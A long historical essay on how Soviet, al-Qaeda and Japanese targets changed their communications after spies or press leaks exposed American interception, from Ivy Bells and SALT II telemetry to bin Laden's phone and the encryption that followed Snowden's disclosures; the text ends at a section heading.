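American negotiators wanted a rule against encryption, but to argue for one, they had to talk about which Soviet signals the United States could hear. Johnson says the NSA therefore opposed letting them discuss specifics. When the Soviet Union encrypted re-entry data in 1978, the problem became urgent enough that the negotiators raised it anyway.

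Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, pressed for a ban. Another press report, *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, says that Washington warned Moscow to stop after the December 1978 test and that people inside the government were debating the administration's handling of the issue. Officials told Kaiser that they did not mind if the Soviets kept encoding tests of an old missile like the SS-18. A Senate aide who opposed the treaty asked how anyone could be sure it was an old missile if part of the signal was in code. The officials replied that American sensors could recognise a familiar test anyway.

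President Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. According to Bernard's booklet, the treaty let each side encrypt telemetry but banned deliberate denial of it "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". An American participant in the talks, interviewed for *Engineer Memoirs*, called the encryption rule a "Catch 22" that Washington had accepted in December 1978.

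The rule could force the side that complained to expose its own intelligence capabilities. Suppose the Soviets encrypt forty channels out of fifty. The United States can object only if it needs some of those forty to check the treaty. To prove that, it has to reveal which channels it had been receiving and what it can work out without them.

The betrayal of listening satellites did more or less lead the Soviet Union to encrypt its missile tests. *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* (Gertz, 1985), a *Washington Times* article based on a secret 1984 government report, describes American complaints about the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20 to the joint commission that handled treaty disputes. The Soviet side asked the Americans to say what information they could not pick up. The Americans refused, because the answer would have shown the limits of their equipment. A Soviet commissioner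 denied hiding data on the SS-25 and added that neither side had strict obligations under SALT II, since the United States had never ratified it.

The secret report said that the United States had no other normal source for the missing data. Outside the government, the Federation of American Scientists took a calmer view in *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). It agreed that the Soviets were exploiting loopholes in the treaty, but it thought the two governments could settle the matter privately and said the Soviets had already made offers to resolve it.

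Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence specialist at the Hoover Institution, told Gertz that the Americans had made their mistake much earlier, when they designed the collection systems. He said the designers had concentrated on sensitivity and the number of channels they could record, and had not asked what the Soviets would do when they found out about a system, as they eventually would. The criticism is fair, because the method worked only while the target transmitted without encryption, but Rhyolite's designers had no obvious way to stop Soviet engineers from encrypting their signals.

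The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, dealt with the problem in 1991 by limiting encryption and requiring the two sides to exchange magnetic tapes of the telemetry from certain test flights. Bernard says the tapes had to contain all the telemetry the missile broadcast during the flight. The Americans therefore no longer had to explain which signals they had missed, and they could compare the tapes with what their own antennas had picked up.

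New START, which took effect in 2011, had no limits on throw-weight and so depended much less on telemetry. It kept the exchange of recordings, for up to five launches a year on each side, but dropped START I's general limits on encryption. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. After the treaty expired in February 2026, no treaty required either government to share its recordings, and both could encrypt every channel.

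## Why did the Soviet Union wait until 1981 to remove a cable tap betrayed in 1980?

On 15 January 1980 Ronald Pelton, who had left the NSA six months earlier, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington. He told the officer on duty that the Americans were tapping a military cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, in the Soviet Far East. In 1981 American satellites saw Soviet ships, including a salvage vessel, anchored over the tap. The US Navy sent the submarine *Parche* to recover the device, but its divers couldn't find it.

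Published accounts don't give the month of the removal, so the delay was somewhere between just under one year and just under two. That seems slow, since the Soviet Union needed no new technology and only had to send a ship. No Soviet explanation seems to have been published. The most likely explanation is that Pelton's first tip was vague, the KGB (the main Soviet intelligence service) didn't question him at length until October 1980, and by then the sea was about to freeze. The KGB may also have wanted to protect Pelton, but there is less evidence for that.

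### A recorder on the seabed

The idea for the tap came from James Bradley, a US naval intelligence officer. According to Popular Mechanics' *How Secret Underwater Wiretapping Helped End the Cold War*, he believed that an unencrypted telephone line ran from the submarine base at Petropavlovsk, on the Kamchatka peninsula, to the Soviet mainland, probably under the Sea of Okhotsk. ClearanceJobs dates the first tap to October 1971, when divers from the submarine *Halibut* attached a device to a five-inch cable 400 feet down. The Americans called the operation Ivy Bells.

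The Soviets had some reason to trust the line. Unlike radio, a seabed cable can't be overheard from a distance, and Soviet territory surrounded most of this sea. Encrypting every call would have required equipment at both ends and making officers use it, which must have looked like a lot of trouble for a line they thought no foreigner could reach. Press reports from Pelton's trial describe the project as both intercepting and decoding Soviet communications, so some of the traffic may have been in code anyway.

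The tap worked by induction. A changing current in a wire produces a changing magnetic field, which produces a small matching current in a nearby conductor, so the divers did not have to cut the cable. *Blind Man's Bluff*, in a passage reproduced in *On Operation Ivy Bells* (2015), describes a connector wrapped around the cable and joined to a box about three feet long, which held a tape recorder and had a lithium-powered battery attached. ClearanceJobs gives the length as 20 feet, perhaps because the Navy later installed a larger model.

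Because the tap didn't cut the cable and caused very little loss of signal, Soviet engineers would have had trouble detecting it by testing the line from the shore. Someone had to inspect the cable underwater. The recordings stayed on the seabed until American divers came back for the tapes, so if the Soviets had removed the device without their ships being seen, the Americans might not have known until the next visit.

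### What Pelton told the Soviets

Pelton had gone bankrupt in April 1979 and resigned from the NSA that July. He called the embassy on 14 January 1980 and went there the next afternoon. The FBI, which was watching the building, photographed only his back. Vitaly Yurchenko, the KGB colonel who interviewed him, was cautious until Pelton showed him an NSA personnel document and began talking about the tap.

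According to *Eavesdropping System Betrayed*, a report in *The Washington Post* (Woodward and Tyler, 1986), he shaved off his beard, dressed like the embassy's workers and left with them on a shuttle bus. He later told the FBI that he had chosen this project for the first meeting because the Soviets could understand it without much technical discussion.

Pelton brought no stolen plans of the tap. *Agent details Pelton's sale of spy secrets* (Gertz, 1986) reported an FBI agent's testimony that Pelton had told the KGB about the system's design and size, purchases of certain parts, and some of the problems in using it. He knew only the tap's general location, and *Super-Secret Work Revealed* (Tyler and Woodward, *The Washington Post*, 1986) reported that he had allegedly pointed it out on a map at his first meeting with the Soviets.

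It is unclear how accurately Pelton marked the tap's location on a map for the Soviets. When FBI agents questioned him in November 1985, he marked a map for them too. William Crowell, a senior NSA official, conceded at the trial that this mark was several hundred miles off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Effort to Show Loss From Spying*. But Pelton made it almost six years after his visit to the embassy, so the mark he made for the Soviets may have been more accurate. His own lawyer suggested that he would have known the exact location, given his clearance.

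The KGB first questioned Pelton at length in Vienna in October 1980. According to Johnson's NSA history, the session lasted some 44 hours but was less productive than it might have been, because the questioners had no expertise in cryptology. Pelton answered from memory, which was very good, but he could only answer the questions he was asked. At a later session, in 1983, the KGB sent a much more skilled interrogator, and Pelton held back very little about his job.

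Pelton probably sold secrets more valuable than the tap. He had written a manual on Soviet cipher systems and worked in the part of the NSA that attacked them. Johnson calls him the most damaging cryptologic spy since the 1940s. But censors have removed the history's account of what he gave away about those ciphers, so the public can't learn from it which Soviet systems the NSA could read, how it read them, or what the Soviet Union changed afterwards. In a 2011 release, the censors even cut the words "cable tapping operation", which a later release restored.

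The NSA's strategy at the trial also helped make the tap the best-known part of the case. To convict Pelton, it had to show the jury at least one valuable secret he had sold. It chose Ivy Bells, which the Soviets already had, and tried to keep everything else out of court. If the Soviet Union responded to Pelton's information on ciphers within weeks, that response is still secret, and the slow removal of the tap may not be typical of how the KGB treated his information.

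### Explaining the delay

Even with a poor map reference, the Soviets knew the route of their own cable, so they only had to search along a line rather than across a whole sea. Even so, if ships had to check 500 miles of cable and could inspect ten miles a day, the search would take 50 working days, not counting delays from storms. Pelton's description of the device's size would have helped the crews recognise it.

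A search of that length would need open water, and ice usually covers much of the Sea of Okhotsk from about December to May. After the Vienna session in October 1980, the Soviets had only a few weeks left before winter, so waiting until the following summer would have been sensible. They would also have needed a ship and crew that could lift something heavy from 400 feet. No published source gives ice or the availability of salvage ships as the reason, so this is an inference from the calendar. It also doesn't explain why the Soviets didn't use the summer of 1980 to act on what Pelton had said in January.

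The KGB may have spent those months deciding whether to believe Pelton. Yurchenko didn't know enough about the NSA's technical work to question him closely, and his story, like the Rhyolite documents, might have been an American deception. Sending a ship to check the cable could have settled the matter, but someone had to persuade the navy to do it.

Some evidence suggests that the Soviet system was slow to use this kind of material. From 1968 the KGB also received American naval cipher keys from a spy ring led by John Walker. Johnson thinks the Soviets may have exploited only a fraction of what the keys could have opened, because their bureaucracy was inefficient. He also says that in Moscow only the officers supervising the Walker operation and a few top KGB officials knew about it. If the KGB guarded Pelton's report as closely, the people who maintained the cable might not have learned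 of the tap for months.

Such secrecy also protects a spy. Removing the tap might have set the Americans looking for a traitor before the KGB had finished with him, which could explain why the Soviets left it alone until after October 1980. But Pelton had already left the NSA and had no new secrets to bring, so the KGB had less to lose than it would have with a serving officer. The Soviets also removed the tap without waiting for his 1983 session. Its loss didn't lead the Americans to Pelton. They identified him only after Yurchenko defected in August 1985 and described a former NSA employee whose name he didn't know. The NSA's initial list of candidates had 954 names, which suggests that Pelton was fairly safe in 1981.

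In the meantime, the Soviets could have responded quietly by leaving the tap in place and moving their most sensitive conversations to another line, or by staging false ones for the recorder. Pelton acknowledged in court that his information allowed them to change their communications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Tricked Him, Admitted Spy Testifies*. If they did so in the spring of 1980, the adaptation lag was only a few months, and the ships in 1981 were just the first countermeasure visible to a satellite. The tapes the Navy recovered might show whether the traffic changed, but the NSA has not published them.

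### Other ways the Soviets might have found it

Pelton may not have been the first to alert the Soviets. He testified that an "event", which he didn't explain in court, had already compromised the project. The Los Angeles Times reported that he placed it "a year or two ago". If he was counting back from the 1986 trial, the event came well after the ships and can't have caused the discovery.

A Boston Globe article, Kaplan and Robinson (1986), *Pelton's 'Top-Secret' Intelligence Not So Secret*, offers a possible explanation. It cites sources in *The Washington Post* who said that the Soviets knew of the programme because an American submarine had collided with a Soviet one in the Sea of Okhotsk. The Soviets would certainly have learned from a collision that American submarines were operating there, but not that there was a recorder on a cable. The collision might have made them more inclined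 to believe a man who told them about the recorder. Kaplan and Robinson's own sources said that the questioning of Pelton led the Soviets to the device.

The general method had also been in the newspapers for years. Associated Press' *Experts say Soviets learned 'nothing new' from NBC show* (1986) notes that *The New York Times* reported in 1975 that American submarines had tapped undersea cables on the Soviet coast. The Okhotsk tap apparently survived for about six years after that report. The Soviets may have searched other cables, searched this one badly, or not believed the story. Without a location, they would have had to inspect every underwater military cable they had. Pelton narrowed the search to one sea. Before he went to the embassy, he had also tried to sell his secrets to the American columnist Jack Anderson. Johnson says Anderson published the information without paying Pelton,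 but does not say whether it included the tap.

Accounts also differ on when the Soviets discovered the tap. Woodward and Tyler's sources said that the Soviets uncovered the operation after two long sessions with Pelton in Vienna, the second in January 1983, which would make the delay at least three years. The 1981 date is better supported, since it rests on a specific sighting of ships and a submarine's failed attempt to recover the missing device. The later date is hard to reconcile with that evidence, and the sources may have been summarising the whole affair.

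### The tunnel that the KGB let the West dig

In Berlin the KGB did leave a tap alone to protect a spy. In the early 1950s the CIA and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service planned to dig a tunnel from the American sector to Soviet military telephone cables on the eastern side. George Blake, a British intelligence officer secretly working for the KGB, took notes at a planning meeting and gave the KGB the details in January 1954, months before digging began.

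The KGB let the work go ahead. The taps began operating in May 1955. In April 1956 heavy rain damaged the cables, which gave Soviet troops an innocent reason to dig there, and they broke into the tunnel. By then more than two years had passed since the betrayal, and the West had listened for about eleven months. Historians generally conclude that most of the traffic was genuine. By most accounts the KGB didn't warn the Soviet army, whose conversations made up much of that traffic.

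Protecting Blake was worth the delay because he was still in his job and could keep supplying British secrets. Very few people knew about the tunnel before the digging began, so an early Soviet move against it would have put him under suspicion. He remained free until 1961. Pelton, however, had retired, and hundreds of people could have betrayed the tap. The Berlin case shows that the KGB was capable of waiting to protect a spy, but it is only weak evidence that the KGB did so in the Sea of Okhotsk.

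### The cipher changes of 1948

Johnson compares Pelton with an earlier spy, William Weisband, a Russian linguist at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. Weisband was in a position to learn which Soviet ciphers the Americans could read. During 1948 the Soviet Union changed its important cipher systems one after another, and the Americans lost most of what they had been reading. Some of them called the worst day, 29 October, "Black Friday".

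American officials came to blame Weisband, though no court ever tried him for espionage. He spent a year in prison for ignoring a grand jury summons. The exact dates of his reports on the ciphers are uncertain, so the adaptation lag is too. The changes came in quick succession, but perhaps not soon after his first warning. Soviet cryptographers might have replaced some of the systems anyway.

If Weisband was the cause, the Soviets accepted a risk to him that they had refused to accept for Blake. They had much more at stake, since the tunnel mostly exposed the army's telephone calls in one country, while broken ciphers exposed messages across the Soviet armed forces and government. New ciphers are also easier to explain than a raid on a secret tunnel, because every government replaces its ciphers from time to time. The Soviets had no such routine explanation for anchoring a salvage ship directly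 over an American tap.

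## Have press leaks made targets abandon monitored communications?

Spies caused most of the compromises described so far, but American officials complain at least as often about newspapers. For years their favourite example was Osama bin Laden's satellite phone. They said that bin Laden stopped using it in August 1998 because *The Washington Times* had revealed that he had one, and that the United States therefore lost its best chance of finding him before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

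That article almost certainly didn't cause bin Laden to change his habits. American missiles had hit one of his camps the day before, which is a much more likely reason. An earlier story in *The Washington Post* is another possible cause, though the evidence for it comes mostly from unnamed CIA officials.

### The phone and the newspapers

The phone was about the size of a laptop and worked through a commercial satellite over the Indian Ocean. The Center for Public Integrity noted in 2001 that even amateurs could overhear such calls with a home-made antenna and a cheap scanner. American signals satellites could also locate the phone, but only while it was logged on to the network.

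The Los Angeles Times article *Hate Unites an Enemy Without an Army* reported that the NSA had recorded or traced hundreds of calls on al-Qaeda's satellite phone from November 1996. It cited evidence from the trial of four men accused of bombing American embassies. The phone's records also came to light after that trial. Fielding and Gadhery (2002) used them to give call totals by country in *Al-Qaeda's Satellite Phone Records Revealed*. These add up to more than 900 calls in two years, including over 260 to Britain.

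These are the dates that matter in the dispute:

- April 1996: A Russian missile killed the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev by homing in on the signal of his satellite phone. Al-Qaeda's leaders followed the case closely, according to the journalist Peter Bergen.
- 1996: *Time* magazine reported that bin Laden used satellite phones, and gave Taliban officials as its source.
- Early 1997: One of bin Laden's associates in London told Bergen that bin Laden generally avoided satellite phones because intelligence agencies could easily monitor them.
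- 7 August 1998: Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people.
- 15 August: A story from the Knight-Ridder newspaper group said that American officials had found evidence against bin Laden in intercepts from his communications network.
- 17 August: *The Washington Post* reported that Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA counterterrorism official, knew of intercepted messages in which bin Laden's associates took credit for the bombings. At about the same time, a new issue of *Time* said that bin Laden "keeps in touch with the world via computers and satellite phones".
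- 20 August: The United States fired cruise missiles at a camp near Khost in Afghanistan, and at a factory in Sudan. Bin Laden had already left the camp.
- 21 August: *The Washington Times* printed a profile of bin Laden by Martin Sieff. More than twenty paragraphs down, it repeated *Time*'s sentence about computers and satellite phones.
- August or October: Bin Laden stopped using the phone. Most accounts say he did so within days of the missile strikes, but Fielding and Gadhery put it two months after the embassy bombings, which would be early October.

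On 21 August, the same day as Sieff's profile, USA Today (1998) published a more revealing article. It explained how American agencies automatically targeted the phone numbers of known terrorists. It also cited a former official on bin Laden's fondness for his phone, and suggested that this might have helped investigators link him to the bombings.

### How *The Washington Times* got the blame

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, found that al-Qaeda's top leaders reacted almost at once to a leak to *The Washington Times* by giving up "a particular means of communication", and that the NSA then had much more trouble intercepting bin Laden's conversations. The Commission's endnote cites Sieff's article and three interviews from late 2003, one of them with a person it calls only "Mary C.", but no intercept or phone record. Just before this finding, the Commission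 noted that since the missile strikes bin Laden had been changing where he slept unpredictably and had added bodyguards.

Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who had worked on counterterrorism at the National Security Council, had already made the accusation in a 2002 book. When WNYC Studios asked Benjamin in 2005 how he knew, he didn't recall a formal briefing, but he remembered that "everyone in the government at that point was saying" that they had lost a fantastic source, and why.

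President George W. Bush repeated the story on 19 December 2005, while criticising *The New York Times* for revealing that the NSA was eavesdropping on Americans without court permission. Glenn Kessler of *The Washington Post* then wrote three articles in four days disputing it. He showed that other news organisations had reported the phone as early as 1996, and that the first two reports relied on the Taliban and bin Laden. Sieff also hadn't written that anyone was monitoring the phone. Within days, according to The Washington Times (2005), the White House spokesman said it was "absolutely wrong" to single out the newspaper. He added that Lee Hamilton, the Commission's vice chairman, agreed that the Commission would not have singled it out had it known of the earlier reports.

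Kessler thought the missiles had changed bin Laden's behaviour. Truthdig's *Bush on Bin Laden’s Satellite Phone* quotes Thomas Blanton, who ran a private archive of declassified documents, making the same point: "Cruise missiles concentrate the mind a lot more than news clips do."

CIA officials told another journalist, Ronald Kessler, that the agency believed bin Laden had reacted to a different article, the *Post* story of 17 August (The Washington Times, 2018). They thought the Knight-Ridder story was too vague to have done as much harm, and that Sieff's article came too late, because bin Laden had stopped using the phone days before it appeared. They also believed that he would have kept using the phone despite the missiles if the press hadn't exposed the intercepts. This accusation is more plausible than the Commission's, because the *Post* did say that someone was intercepting al-Qaeda's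 messages. Cannistraro himself later weakened the claim by saying in a letter to the editor that he had no current access to intelligence on collection techniques.

### What each side would need to show

The CIA's version requires the phone to have gone unused from some point between 17 and 20 August, before the missiles landed. That would be hard to establish even with perfect records. About 900 calls in two years is little more than one a day, and people tend to make calls in bunches, so two or three days without calls wouldn't show that he had given up the phone. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the NSA regularly listened in until the strikes, but that may be too imprecise to rule out a day or two without calls.

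If the missile explanation is right, the records should show calls up to 20 August and none afterwards. Such records would fit almost as well with the claim that Sieff's article ended the calls, because it came out the next morning. Blaming the article therefore requires evidence from inside al-Qaeda. Glenn Kessler said he might be persuaded by an intercept in which a member mentioned *The Washington Times* and said that they had to turn off the phone. Jack Shafer of *Slate*, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, was prepared to believe that al-Qaeda read the paper but wanted "a stronger chain of causation".

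If Fielding and Gadhery are right about October, every account of an immediate reaction is doubtful. But bin Laden shared the phone with his military commander and often had subordinates make his calls. He could have stopped speaking on it in August while others used it for several more weeks, which would reconcile the dates. The Commission also never said that its "particular means of communication" was this phone. American investigators obtained the billing records for 1996 to 1998, according to a *Newsweek* report carried by Dawn, so they should know the date of the last outgoing call.

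Bergen (2018), in *Sarah Sanders is wrong*, thinks that by August 1998 bin Laden needed no newspaper to tell him that satellite phones were risky. The Center for Public Integrity agrees that he probably knew about the eavesdropping, but suggests that he may not have known that satellites could locate him. He should have learned that from Dudayev's death. Even so, he may have doubted that the Americans would fire missiles at him until they did. In that case, the Americans compromised their own method by acting on the intelligence it produced.

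By 2001 al-Qaeda was apparently exploiting the Americans' interest in bin Laden's phone by using it as a decoy. CBS News reported that a bodyguard named Tabarak, credited with engineering bin Laden's escape from the mountains of Tora Bora late that year, had the phone when he was captured. By the usual account, he had carried it away from bin Laden so that anyone tracking the signal would follow him instead.

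### The intercepted al-Qaeda messages of August 2013

A later leak about al-Qaeda supports the officials' case better. On 2 August 2013 the United States issued a worldwide travel alert and announced that it would close about twenty embassies and consulates. *The New York Times* reported that the government had intercepted messages between senior al-Qaeda figures, but withheld their names at American officials' request. Two days later the McClatchy newspaper group named them as Ayman al-Zawahiri, who had succeeded bin Laden, and Nasser al-Wuhayshi, the head of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

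At the end of September, Eric Schmitt and Michael Schmidt reported in *The New York Times* that analysts had since seen a sharp drop in al-Qaeda's use of a major communications channel the United States was monitoring. Al-Qaeda still made some use of the channel, and the decline was steepest among operatives in Yemen. If the officials were right, al-Qaeda adapted in less than eight weeks. The officials thought this leak had done more immediate damage than Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, which had begun in June, because particular people learned from it that someone had read a specific exchange.

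Wuhayshi could work out from the published names which of his messages the Americans had, and so which channel to avoid. Bin Laden couldn't have learned anything comparable from Sieff. But the officials were anonymous and didn't identify the channel or give figures for the drop. McClatchy's Washington bureau chief replied that the paper had confirmed the story with several sources inside and outside the Yemeni government, and that none of them had asked it to withhold anything.

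The government had also given al-Qaeda a strong hint by closing American embassies across the region. Zawahiri and Wuhayshi knew what they had been discussing and could easily have guessed the reason. American drones struck repeatedly in Yemen during the same two weeks, which would have made anyone there more careful with electronic messages. The drop could have come from the closures, the strikes, the names or all of them, and nobody outside the agencies has the data to separate their effects.

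### Did Japan notice the Midway story?

On 7 June 1942, as the Battle of Midway was ending, the *Chicago Tribune* reported on its front page that the US Navy had known of Japan's plans in advance. The article listed many of the Japanese ships by name. Its author, Stanley Johnston, had seen a copy of a secret message from Admiral Chester Nimitz while travelling home on a Navy transport. The article didn't mention codebreaking, but a careful Japanese reader might have suspected it from the list of ships.

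The codebreakers had got the information by reading JN-25, the Japanese navy's main operational code. To encode a message, a clerk replaced each word or phrase with a five-digit number from a codebook, then disguised that number by adding another from a second book. Replacing the books would stop the codebreakers from reading the messages for a time, so the U.S. Navy waited anxiously to see whether Japan would do so.

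Japan introduced new codebooks in mid-August, about ten weeks after the story, and some Americans blamed the *Tribune*. But Japan changed its codebooks periodically. It had last done so in late May, before the battle, after weeks of delay in getting new copies to ships and bases across the Pacific. The August change may also have been a response to the American landing on Guadalcanal on 7 August, where marines might capture codebooks, although a week would have been very little time to print and deliver replacements.

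Japan's later actions suggest that it hadn't understood the leak. It kept the same kind of code, and American codebreakers learned to read it again. In April 1943 they read the travel plans of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's fleet, and American fighters shot down his aircraft. Japan's navy would be unlikely to have sent his itinerary in that kind of code if it had believed the enemy was reading its messages. Historians have also found no Japanese document showing that anyone in Tokyo realized from the article that the Americans were doing so.

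The American authorities then gave Japan more chances to notice. In August, the Justice Department announced a grand jury investigation of the *Tribune*, which collapsed because the Navy wouldn't explain to the jurors why the story was dangerous. At the end of that month, Congressman Elmer Holland attacked the newspaper in the House and said outright that the Navy had broken the Japanese code. His public statement seems to have had no effect, which is remarkable even though Japan had no embassy in wartime Washington to send home newspapers and its naval officers had great confidence in their code.

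### James Bruce's case against leaks

The most developed argument that press leaks do serious harm comes from James Bruce, the former CIA analyst whose history of denial and deception appears earlier. In a 2003 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, he argued that collection often works only while the target is ignorant of the details, and that foreign intelligence services study the American press closely because it gives them those details for almost nothing. One story may reveal little, but a patient reader can combine many of them. He thought American law did too little to deter leaks, and he wanted new laws that would cover journalists as well as the officials who talk to them. In 2002, according to Truthdig, he said the government should do whatever it took to stop leaks, even "sending SWAT teams into journalists' homes".

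One of Bruce's examples is much stronger than the bin Laden phone. In January 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the United States could listen to the countdowns for Soviet missile tests. The countdowns lasted eight hours, long enough for American aircraft to reach the area where the missiles came down. Bruce says that Moscow then cut the countdown broadcasts to four hours, too short for the aircraft to get there, and that the United States spent millions of dollars rebuilding an airfield in Alaska to make up for it. The countermeasure matches what the newspaper revealed, as one would expect if the leak had caused it. But launch crews also get faster with practice, so it would help to know how soon after the article the change came.

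Critics answer that officials choose the examples and withhold the evidence. Blanton told *The Washington Post* that a few intelligence professionals had created the phone story because they wanted an official secrets act, a law that would make publishing secrets a crime. He may be wrong about their motives, since Benjamin seems to have believed what he had heard. But the story was a leading argument for tougher laws for several years before a reporter discredited it by searching a newspaper archive.

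Bruce replies that the best evidence of harm is secret, and that publishing it would make the harm worse. The Navy had this problem with the *Tribune* grand jury. The difficulty is real, but it isn't evidence that the secret cases are strong. Some published cases are evidence against such harm. For instance, the American tap in the Sea of Okhotsk survived for about six years after a newspaper reported that submarines were tapping Soviet cables.

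Someone can also believe that some leaks do great damage without wanting to punish every newspaper that prints a secret. The same week Benjamin defended his account of the bin Laden phone, he wrote in *Slate* that *The New York Times*'s story on warrantless eavesdropping had not compromised American intelligence at all.

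## What changed in communications after the Snowden disclosures?

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. The effects of his disclosures are easier to study than those of the other press leaks of 1998 and 2013, because outsiders can count how many web pages use encryption or how many people read a Wikipedia article. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies could check how far al-Qaeda's traffic fell after those other leaks. Technology companies changed a great deal in the years after Snowden's disclosures, while ordinary users changed much less. Researchers disagree about how much jihadist groups changed.

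### What the documents exposed

The first stories, published on 5 and 6 June 2013, described a secret court order that made the telephone company Verizon give the NSA its customers' call records, and PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails and other data from American internet companies. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) reproduce an NSA list of when collection from each company began, from Microsoft in September 2007 to Apple in October 2012. The American government replied that the law behind PRISM was public and widely discussed. Marthews and Tucker answer that few people had understood how much the law allowed.

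Later in June *The Guardian* reported that Britain's GCHQ was copying traffic from transatlantic fibre-optic cables. On 30 October *The Washington Post* reported that GCHQ and the NSA were also tapping the private links between the data centres of Google and Yahoo, under a programme called MUSCULAR. Google encrypted data travelling to and from users but removed the encryption at the edge of its own network, so the data moved between its data centres unencrypted. An NSA sketch had a smiley face at the point where Google removed the encryption. The *Post* said that MUSCULAR had sent 181 million new records to NSA headquarters in 30 days.

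In September several newspapers reported that the NSA had also worked to weaken commercial encryption. Suspicion fell on a random-number generator approved by NIST, the American standards institute. Encryption programs draw their keys from such generators, so anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys. Two Microsoft researchers had shown in 2007 that this generator could contain a back door, but NIST had kept it as an approved option. Within a week of the newspaper stories, NIST told people to stop using it.

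Cable taps and PRISM call for different countermeasures. Encrypting a link protects its traffic from a cable tap, but not from PRISM if the company holds the keys and has to obey a legal order.

### Companies and standards

Most encryption on the web uses HTTPS, the protected version of the system browsers use to fetch pages. Someone tapping the line can usually still see which site the browser contacts, but not which page it loads. With end-to-end encryption, as on WhatsApp, only the users' own devices hold the keys, so the company can't read the messages either.

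| Change | Position before June 2013 | In use | Months after June 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google encrypts links between data centres | Approved in 2012 | By November 2013 | 5 |
| Yahoo Mail uses HTTPS by default | Optional since January 2013 | January 2014 | 7 |
| Yahoo encrypts links between data centres | No announced plan | March 2014 | 9 |
| WhatsApp adds end-to-end encryption | Encryption only between phone and server | November 2014 on Android, April 2016 for all users | 17 and 34 |
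| Let's Encrypt offers free certificates to the public | In development since 2012 | December 2015 | 30 |

Google was fast partly because it had already decided to act. Its officials told *The Washington Post* in September 2013 that the company had approved the work the year before and sped it up in June. Yahoo had announced no such plan, but it still finished five months after the *Post* revealed the tap. Both companies knew from the story which links were exposed, and each controlled the equipment at both ends.

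Encrypting email between different companies required cooperation, because a message travels encrypted only if the sending and receiving servers both support it. In May 2014 Facebook reported that it could encrypt 58% of the notification emails it sent to users. By August the figure was 95%, largely because Microsoft and Yahoo had switched encryption on. A group of German providers had already announced in August 2013 that they would encrypt all mail passing between them.

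Someone who can alter traffic as well as copy it can defeat this kind of mail encryption fairly easily. The two servers first agree in plain text to use encryption, and an attacker can delete that part of the exchange so that they send the mail unencrypted. In a 2015 study, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found that this happened to 96% of the mail Gmail received from Tunisia. An agency that only listens to a cable can't do this, and one that alters the traffic risks discovery.

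The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, responded in May 2014 with RFC 7258. It calls pervasive monitoring "a technical attack" and says designers of new standards should make it harder where they can. The document did not itself encrypt any traffic, and one of the standards that followed, version 1.3 of the protocol behind HTTPS, appeared only in August 2018. This version hides the certificate that a website sends to identify itself, which a listener could previously read. Engineers also had other reasons for writing it, including speed and a series of attacks on older versions, so the disclosures deserve only part of the credit.

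Let's Encrypt is a clearer case of a change that people often credit to Snowden but that began before his disclosures. A website needs a certificate to use HTTPS, and its owner once had to buy one and install it by hand. Two groups of engineers began working on a free, automatic certificate service in 2012 and started working together in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden story. The disclosures may have made it easier to find sponsors.

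The share of web pages loaded over HTTPS has more than doubled since 2013. In Mozilla's Firefox browser, it was below 30% in late 2013, about 40% in December 2015, 67% at the end of 2017 and 77% a year later. Google reported in 2025 that the share in Chrome had risen from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, depending on the type of device, and had then levelled off.

It is hard to say how much of this growth came from the disclosures. The public Firefox figures start only after them, so they can't show whether the trend changed in June 2013. HTTPS was already spreading. Gmail had made it the default in January 2010, and Facebook and Twitter had followed by the middle of 2013. The fastest growth in Firefox came in 2017, when Let's Encrypt was issuing millions of certificates and Chrome had begun to warn users about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords. Google had also given encrypted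 sites a small advantage in its search rankings since August 2014. Some of the people behind these measures had the NSA in mind, but the measures were also meant to protect users from criminals on public Wi-Fi and internet providers that inserted advertisements into pages.

### Did Snowden bring encryption forward by seven years?

James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, told journalists in April 2016 that the disclosures had accelerated the onset of commercial encryption by seven years. The Intercept's *Spy Chief Complains That Edward Snowden Sped Up Spread of Encryption* (2016) reports that when its reporter pressed him to explain the figure, Clapper said it came from the NSA, and that what the agency had "forecasted for seven years ahead, three years ago" had already arrived.

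Clapper's explanation doesn't quite give seven years. A forecast made in 2013 for seven years ahead is a forecast for 2020, so if the world reached that level in 2016, encryption arrived four years early. For it to have arrived seven years early, the NSA's 2013 forecast would have to have been for 2023. Clapper was speaking off the cuff and may have misstated it, but the government hasn't published the forecast, so nobody can check.

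The comparison is also weak because a forecast can be wrong for reasons unrelated to Snowden. Firefox users loaded a little over 40% of pages through HTTPS in the spring of 2016. If the NSA had expected the web to reach that level only in 2020, starting from less than 30%, it was predicting growth of about two percentage points a year. That seems low for a period in which some of the largest sites had just switched. NBC Bay Area cites digital rights and security experts who were puzzled about how officials had reached the figure. One of them, Amie Stepanovich of the group Access Now, said of Clapper, "He's speculating on what would have happened if what happened didn't happen."

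Clapper's claim is more believable for messaging. WhatsApp had finished rolling out end-to-end encryption to about a billion people three weeks before he spoke. Apple's iMessage had used it since 2011, but few people in 2013 would have expected the world's largest messaging service to adopt it so soon. Even for messaging, nobody can say whether the disclosures sped up adoption by one year or ten.

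### Ordinary users

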